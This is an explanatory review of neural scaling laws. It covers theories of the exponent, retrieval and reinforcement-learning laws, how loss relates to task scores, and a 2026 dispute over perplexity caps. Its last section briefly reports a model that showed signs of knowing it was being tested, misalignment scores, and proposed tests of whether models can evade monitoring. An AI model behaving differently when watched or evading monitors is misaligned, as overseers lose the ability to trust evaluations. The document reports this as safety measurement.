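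In their other experiments, merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader groups left the exponent unchanged, while adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it substantially. The exponent seems to depend mainly on the inputs and much less on the labels. A lab can therefore probably keep its old exponent after regrouping its labels, but should measure it again after switching to a noisier camera. Widening the network raised the exponent, up to a certain width.

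### Power law in, power law out

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, look at how much a dataset varies in different directions. Each CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 colour values, and a direction is a combination of these values. The images differ a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. The dataset's spectrum is the amount of variation along each direction, ranked from largest to smallest. For CIFAR-10 and Wikipedia text, the variation falls as a power of rank, roughly rank^−(1+s), from about the tenth direction onwards.

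Maloney and colleagues found an exact solution for a simplified network that passes the data through a random layer and trains only the final layer. When data are scarce, the loss falls as D^(−s), where D is the size of the dataset. When the model is the bottleneck, the loss falls as N^(−s), where N is the number of features. Each curve levels off once the other resource becomes the limit. Data that vary equally in all directions produce no scaling law. The researchers sum this up as "power-law in, power-law out", meaning that the loss follows a power law when the variance of the data across directions does.

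The model also shows how a scaling law could end. Suppose the data have only M directions in total. With good regularisation, the loss is proportional to

(1/N + 1/D)^s − (1/M)^s

For an unlimited model and s = 0.3, the loss is 13 per cent below the straight power law when D is a thousandth of M, and 50 per cent below it when D is a tenth of M. The curve bends downwards, whereas a loss floor bends it upwards. Maloney and colleagues found no sign of this downward bend in the published results for language models, which suggests that text has far more directions than those models had parameters or training tokens.

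A random layer slightly lowered s in the image data, so a network's design can in principle affect the exponent. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) works out how such layers change a power-law spectrum.

Each account needs one number to match a measured exponent.

| Account | What sets the exponent | Exponent | Value for an exponent of 0.1 | Value for an exponent of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
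| Hutter | item frequencies fall as rank^−(1+s) | s/(1 + s) | s = 0.11 | s = 0.43 |
| Bahri and colleagues | number of dimensions, d | 4/d | d = 40 | d = 13 |
| Maloney and colleagues | variation falls as rank^−(1+s) | s | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 |

All three accounts can fit text and images equally well after the fact, so a measured exponent can't show which is right. A stronger test is to measure the property of the data separately and predict the exponent from it.

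### Predicting the exponent from the text itself

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) did this for language in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They propose that a model trained on more data can use words from further back to predict the next one. A word 30 tokens back has only a weak statistical link to the next word, and in a small corpus that link can't be distinguished from chance.

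The prediction uses two properties of a corpus. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). Uncertainty about the next token also falls as a reader sees more of the preceding tokens, and the part that further context could still remove shrinks as n^(−γ), where n is now the number of tokens seen.

An estimate of a correlation from D tokens has random error proportional to D^(−1/2). The link at distance n therefore stands out from the noise only if n^(−β) is larger than D^(−1/2), which is true up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)). If a model makes good use of everything within that distance, the loss it could still remove is that distance raised to the power −γ. So

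removable loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

They measured both properties on TinyStories, the collection of simple stories, and on WikiText. The last three rows are calculated from their values.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Data needed to double the usable context | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |
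| Fall in removable loss when the context doubles | 20% | 17% |
| Data needed to halve the removable loss | 42 times (33 to 56) | 136 times (65 to 390) |

They then trained transformers of two designs from scratch on slices of each corpus. The measured exponents agreed with the prediction within the error ranges over as many as 10 of the first 12 dataset sizes on TinyStories and all 8 on WikiText. The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths will fall on a single line after rescaling by γ and β, and they did so fairly well. For one design trained on TinyStories, the curves lined up better with β between 0.6 and 0.7. Those values would imply an exponent of 0.23 to 0.27, yet the measured loss curve still agreed with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

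This is the best evidence so far that the statistics of a text set its exponent, but it is of limited use for planning. Estimating γ requires a well-trained language model, because counting every possible context is infeasible. The fit for γ also does not subtract a floor from the loss, and this omission can distort the exponent. The usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while large commercial models use contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. As the last row of the table shows, a modest uncertainty in the exponent leads to a sixfold uncertainty in how much data to buy.

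The assumption about γ is a version of Hilberg's hypothesis, a conjecture about how the uncertainty of text falls as the context lengthens. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) reports that, in estimates from a text-compression program, this pattern holds more uniformly than Zipf's law. Cagnetta and colleagues consider the paper's attempt to derive neural scaling from word frequencies highly stylised and doubt that it captures links between distant words.

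### Search: a different formula

Outside pretraining, the form of the scaling law may change as well as its exponents. Dense retrieval is a search method in which a network converts each query and document into a list of numbers, and the search returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. Developers usually make the network by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, and the unit of data is one distinct pair of a query and a relevant document.

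Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, a family of language models from 2018, on between 5,000 and 320,000 pairs. The models had 0.5 to 86 million parameters, not counting embeddings. Fu and Zhan trained each of the 35 combinations until it overfitted and recorded its lowest held-out loss. The best fit was

L = 100.28 · N^(−0.161) · U^(−0.206)

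where U is the number of distinct pairs. Doubling the pairs lowers the loss by 13 per cent, and doubling the model lowers it by 11 per cent. The formula explained 99 per cent of the variation, compared with 96 per cent for the additive form and 88 per cent for the form of Kaplan and colleagues. When Fu and Zhan fitted it to the 15 smallest combinations, it predicted the other 20 with an average error of 3.1 per cent.

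By Fu and Zhan's formula, smaller models gain more from extra data, unlike on WebText2, where larger models gained more. Going from 5,000 to 320,000 pairs lowers the loss by 0.88 for a model with 3.4 million parameters and by 0.53 for one with 86 million. Fu and Zhan explain their result by suggesting that model capacity is more useful when data are plentiful, but their formula doesn't imply this. It gives every model the same percentage reduction in loss, which is a smaller absolute reduction when the loss is already low.

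The fitted floor is zero. Fu and Zhan suggest that a large enough model with enough pairs might capture everything relevant to the task. The true floor may also be above zero, with none of the runs getting close enough to it for a fit to detect it.

Larger models needed fewer steps to reach their lowest loss, so the compute for fine-tuning grew only as N^0.49 · U^0.92. Combined with the loss formula, this means that at any budget, doubling the compute lowers the loss by 20 per cent if the lab uses a larger pretrained model and by 14 per cent if it uses more pairs. There is therefore no optimal split between model size and data, and the best plan is always to use the largest pretrained model that the lab can obtain and run.

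Fu and Zhan compared this advice with the additive law's. The additive plan, a 26-million-parameter model with about 40,000 pairs, reached a loss of 0.720, while an 86-million-parameter model with about half as many pairs reached 0.690. The larger model used 8 per cent more compute, which by the fitted formulas accounts for roughly half of the gap, and the lowest loss typically varied by about 0.02 between learning rates. The test therefore only weakly supports the advice. The calculation also ignores the compute for pretraining the larger model, which is reasonable only if someone else has already pretrained it.

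Training settings copied from language model pretraining would not suit this data. The compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has no equivalent here, where 86 million parameters do well with 20,000 pairs. The four-pass rule would stop training far too early, since the two models in the comparison reached their lowest loss after roughly 100 and 65 passes. Each pass is probably less repetitive than a pass over text, because training compares every query with 256 random passages and the relevant one. Weight decay settings don't transfer either. For one model size, the best coefficient was about 2 with 320,000 pairs and doubled each time the number of pairs halved. These values are so high because the learning rate was tiny.

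### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its actions. Value-based methods train a network to estimate the total future reward of each possible action. The unit of data is a transition, which records one situation, the action the agent took, the reward and the next situation. The agent stores transitions and trains on them many times. It collects them as it learns, so the quality of the data depends on how good the agent already is.

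Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, measure success by the reward an agent earns. They ask how much compute and data it needs to reach a given score, and write the compute as

C ∝ σ · N · D

where D is the number of transitions needed for that score and σ is the number of training updates per new transition. D itself depends on σ and N, because more updates or a larger network can reduce the number of transitions the agent needs. The formula leaves out batch size, since processors handle a batch in parallel, so it tracks training time better than the number of operations. With two updates per transition and batches of 256, training uses each transition about 512 times on average.

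In one set of experiments, networks with widths from 256 to 4,096 learned to control simulated bodies, including a crawling humanoid, with batch sizes from 4 to 4,096. Larger batches always made the network fit its training data better. They also raised the error on held-out transitions in small networks, but large networks did not have this problem. More updates per transition lowered the largest usable batch size. In the language models of Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, network size had no direct effect on the useful batch size.

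The training targets appear to be the cause. A value network learns partly from its own estimates of what will happen next, and a small network produces poor estimates. Fu and colleagues tested this by training a second network that only imitated the targets and had no influence on them. The second network had a high held-out error at any size when the targets came from a small main network, but even a fairly small second network matched the targets from a large main network well.

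Experience with small text datasets would therefore mislead a lab planning such a run. Repeated text harms larger language models sooner, so a lab short of data might choose a smaller network and reuse the data more. In these experiments, however, larger networks resisted overfitting better. A lab would also need to measure the split between network size and updates for its own task. Fu and colleagues fitted it to averages over one group of seven tasks and another of six, and separately to each of four harder tasks. They also account for the cost of data, as Bryant and Liu did for text, by limiting the sum of compute and δ · D, where δ is the cost of a transition relative to compute.

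### What to measure again in a new domain

The laws differ first because the unit of data is defined differently, which changes what a pass, a ratio or a price means. They also differ because the compute needed per unit varies. The rule C ≈ 6ND is reliable for text that a model sees once, but in retrieval the number of useful passes depended on model size, and in reinforcement learning the number of passes is chosen as part of the budget.

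The exponents and the form of the law need a new fit too. A lab that planned a retrieval model using the data exponent of 0.103 from web text would conclude that halving the loss takes about 840 times as many pairs, but under the retrieval law it takes 29 times as many. A wrong form is harder to notice. The additive law explained 96 per cent of the variation in retrieval but still led to the weaker plan, so it is worth fitting at least two forms and checking whether they lead to different budgets. Batch size, learning rate and regularisation also need retuning, preferably at more than one model size.

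The same method has worked well for both language and retrieval, with a grid of small runs predicting the results of larger ones to within a few per cent. The rule of equalising gains per unit of budget also applies, unless one option reaches its limit first, as the pretrained model does in retrieval.

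## Does a lower predicted loss mean better performance on other tasks?

Most scaling laws predict loss on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Labs usually want their models to do other things, such as answer medical questions correctly or write programs that run. Among models trained on the same data, a lower loss is a good sign of better performance across many tasks, though it doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task. When models are trained on different data, the one with the lower loss can perform worse on other tasks.

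### Loss on other text

Kaplan and colleagues tested this in 2020. They trained models only on WebText2 and measured their loss on Books Corpus, English Wikipedia, Common Crawl and a set of books from the internet. On each of these, loss fell with model size as a power law with nearly the same exponent as on WebText2. The gap between the loss on WebText2 and the loss on each other collection was small and grew very slowly.

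They also compared fully trained models of various sizes with one large model at different points in its training. Models with the same loss on WebText2 had about the same loss on the other text, whether they were small and fully trained or large and partly trained. The number of layers made no difference either. A lab choosing between model size and run length can therefore use the loss on its own held-out data. For example, if the loss on Wikipedia is always 0.2 nats higher, the plan with the lowest loss on the held-out data also has the lowest loss on Wikipedia.

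The four collections are mostly ordinary English prose, so the result may not hold for code or Swahili. Every model also trained on WebText2, so the test can't show whether a model trained on different text but with the same WebText2 loss would do as well on Wikipedia. Loss on other text is also an average over tokens, while most task scores depend on whether a final answer is right.

### How a smooth loss gives an abrupt score

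Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right with the same probability, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step, in nats | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
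| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

If a task requires ten correct steps in a row, raising the accuracy per step from 50 to 70 per cent halves the loss per step but hardly changes the score on the whole task. Raising it from 90 to 99 per cent lowers the loss per step by only 0.1 nats but raises the score from 35 to 90 per cent. A model with 50 per cent accuracy per step will fail all of 100 such problems about nine times in ten, so a lab could not predict the later rise from that test score.

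A score that gives credit for each correct step would rise gradually and give the lab an earlier signal. However, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) note in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that changing the metric removes only some of the sudden jumps reported in the literature.

Scores can also fall while loss improves. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options. A small model gives the right answer a probability of 30 per cent, a popular misconception 25 per cent, and the other two options 22.5 per cent each. A larger model has learned that the other two are implausible, and gives the right answer 40 per cent and the misconception 45 per cent. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 1.20 to 0.92 nats, but the model now picks the misconception. A still larger model may learn why the misconception is wrong, and the score then rises again.

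A third problem is that a task may depend on a skill that matters for very few tokens in the held-out text. If only one token in 1,000 requires that skill, a one-nat improvement on those tokens lowers the average loss by 0.001 nats, far less than the difference of about 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues saw between identical runs.

### How often the trend is clean

In the best case, researchers can fit the score on a task with

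score = a · e^(c · L) + b

where L is the loss on a held-out set and a, b and c are fitted constants. The ten-step problem follows this formula exactly if L is the loss per step, with a = 1, b = 0 and c = −10. After the loss has been transformed in this way, the trend is a straight line that a lab can extend to larger models.

Lourie and colleagues checked how often real tasks behave like this, using 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested a large set of models in 2024. They sorted the trends in performance into six types. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy, or showed no trend.

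The proportion might be different for another set of tasks, since it comes from one group's models and one group's choice of tests. Some of the irregular trends may also come from the experiments. Lourie and colleagues took ten tasks that Gadre and colleagues shared with a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues, and measured the loss of both sets of models on C4. On three of the tasks, the trends looked different in the two studies:

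- On CommonsenseQA, the scores of Gadre and colleagues went up and down, while those of Magnusson and colleagues followed a clean law. Gadre and colleagues had offered fewer answer choices for each question.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend appeared over the wider range in the first.
- On MMLU, both sets of models improved, but the shape and noisiness of the trend differed.

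Gadre and colleagues had more success with averages, predicting the average error over 17 tasks for models that used more than 20 times the compute of those in the fit. This is compatible with the low success rate on single tasks. Averaging over 17 tasks cuts independent noise by about a factor of four, and if sudden jumps happen at different losses on different tasks, the average changes fairly smoothly. But a good forecast of the average may not reveal a fall in the score that a lab cares about most.

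### Why the training data have to stay the same

Which training set looks better can depend on the held-out text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a mix of text and code, and plotted their task scores against loss. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, the two groups fell on the same line when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at any given loss.

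The likely reason is that a model trained mostly on web prose predicts code badly. If it still matches the code loss of a model trained on a mixture that includes code, it is probably a stronger model overall and so does better on English passages. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, changing the held-out text reversed the ranking. Models trained on RedPajama looked better when the held-out text was C4, and models trained on C4 looked better when it was code.

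Models trained on the same data are much easier to compare. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models pretrained on the same data have roughly the same capabilities when they have the same loss. This held across changes in model size, training settings, architecture and even the tokeniser. The result doesn't let anyone predict what those capabilities will be at a given loss.

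The condition is a serious problem for anyone choosing data. A lab can trust the loss when it compares two model sizes on one corpus, but comparing a strict filter with a loose one, or mixtures with different weights, changes the data that the rule requires to stay fixed. Mohri and colleagues, for instance, argued for unfiltered text mainly from loss rather than task scores.

Predicted loss is probably a safer guide to performance on other tasks when the subsets are random samples of one corpus. Such subsets differ in size but contain the same mixture of text, so comparing 1 billion random tokens with 10 billion is close to the case that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested. Repeating a small subset many times may weaken the link between loss and performance, because a model that memorises part of the subset learns something different from one that sees new text throughout.

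To compare filters or mixtures, a lab can measure loss on several held-out sets, including one that resembles the intended use. If the candidates rank in the same order on every set, the ranking is fairly trustworthy. If the order changes between sets, as it did with C4 and code, the lab needs to train the leading candidates at a larger size and test them on the tasks themselves. Even then, small models may all score close to guessing, as in the first rows of the ten-step example.

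### Tuning small models before comparing them

Holding the data fixed helps only if the measured loss reflects the model rather than poorly chosen training settings. Lourie and colleagues tested this in 2026 by fitting scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and predicting the loss of models with up to 268 million. They drew training settings at random for each model size. With 4 draws per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 it was too noisy to estimate. The law was clear with 64 draws, but predictions were accurate only with 256.

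Small models need this much searching because good settings are rare for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million parameters. Four draws therefore have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one good setting for the small model and a 73 per cent chance for the larger one, and the small model needs 16 draws to reach 73 per cent. The threshold of 0.1 bits per character is also loose, since at about four characters per token it is nearly 0.3 nats per token, several times the gap between most competing plans.

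The smallest models train in less than an hour on one processor, so a search of this size is practical. It is most useful for decisions about the network. Lourie and colleagues used their method to study where to place normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal values in a steady range. Placing them before each main operation worked better as models grew. Lourie and colleagues relied on the link that Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found to treat this as a result about capability. They add that research on data probably needs different techniques.

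Their results are also a reason to be careful when comparing subsets on tiny models. If a lab tunes its settings on one subset and reuses them on another, the second will look worse than it is, and this error is largest at the sizes that take the least compute to test.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Many labs fine-tune a pretrained model on their target data instead of training from scratch. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez and other researchers at OpenAI measured how much pretraining reduces the need for target data by pretraining models on text and fine-tuning them on Python code. For each fine-tuned model, they estimated how much Python code a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss from scratch. The amount beyond what the fine-tuned model used is the "effective data transferred".

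For example, if a model fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of Python has the same loss as one trained from scratch on 500 million, pretraining has supplied the equivalent of 490 million tokens. When fine-tuning data were scarce, this amount grew as a power of both model size and the number of fine-tuning tokens. On a small fixed dataset, models trained from scratch stopped improving with size, while pretrained models kept improving, though more slowly than with unlimited data.

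A lab with 10 million tokens of its own therefore has a good reason to start from the largest pretrained model it can run. Fu and Zhan reached the same conclusion for search in 2026. But both studies measured loss on the fine-tuning data, so neither shows how well the fine-tuned models perform on other tasks.

Transfer also depends on how similar the pretraining text is to the target. A lab that plans to fine-tune on code may do better to pretrain on a corpus with more code, even if the loss on general text is slightly higher. A loss averaged over general text can fail to reflect this benefit, for the same reason that it fails to reflect rare skills.

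### The 2026 dispute over perplexity

Developers of the largest models now follow pretraining with a long stage of reinforcement learning. In November 2026 a public argument began about how well the pretraining loss predicts what such a model can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers. The logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy loss. Pachocki wanted labs to agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

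Perplexity is useful for this purpose because it summarises many abilities in one number, it doesn't saturate as a benchmark does once models answer every question, and a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics.

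Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using it alone as a limit, mainly because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

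The table's figures come from Kaplan's post, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so losses are comparable only within a company.

| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
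| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

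GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores span 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o supports Pachocki's case better. Neither had the heavy reinforcement learning of o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities" but no upper bound.

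Among the 2026 Claude models, the gain in score for a given drop in loss varied widely. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.2 and the November model, the loss fell by 0.012, six times as much, but the score rose by only 6.9 points.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimates how much capability improves when pretraining loss stays the same. It uses 19 reasoning models, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, whose developers also released the pretrained version. The pretrained model's loss and the release date together explained 90 per cent of the variation in the models' capability index. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the rate at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75 per cent).

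If this holds elsewhere, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold for closed models, or if a cap on the first stage led labs to put all their effort into the later ones. The release date also reflects every change over time, including better pretraining data that a general loss doesn't detect, so some of the 6.9 points may not come from reinforcement learning.

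There is also disagreement about what OpenAI's curve measures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss on held-out data from its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022 to 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and notes that a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have shifted the figures. Ivanov's results make the choice of code look less worrying, because after adjusting for tokenisers he got much the same answer with code, web text and a mixture of other sources. However, his 19 models are not OpenAI's. According to 机器之心, METR also found that progress on OpenAI's capability index had not sped up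 as much as the fall in its loss.

Kaplan's other objections concern incentives. A lab could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be very capable. A cap on pretraining might also push labs towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated tests, its smallest current model scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and its largest scored 2.67, but the largest also showed the most signs of knowing it was being tested. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure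 of how much AI speeds up AI research.

Lowering the learning rate at the end of a run reliably reduces the loss, and scaling-law studies count this as an improvement. If much of the reduction disappears after reinforcement learning, a lab that chooses between two subsets based on a few hundredths of a nat may be relying on a difference its users wouldn't notice. The two labs' curves don't establish how large a difference in loss survives the later stages of training. To find out, a lab would have to put several pretrained models through the same reinforcement learning and compare the results.
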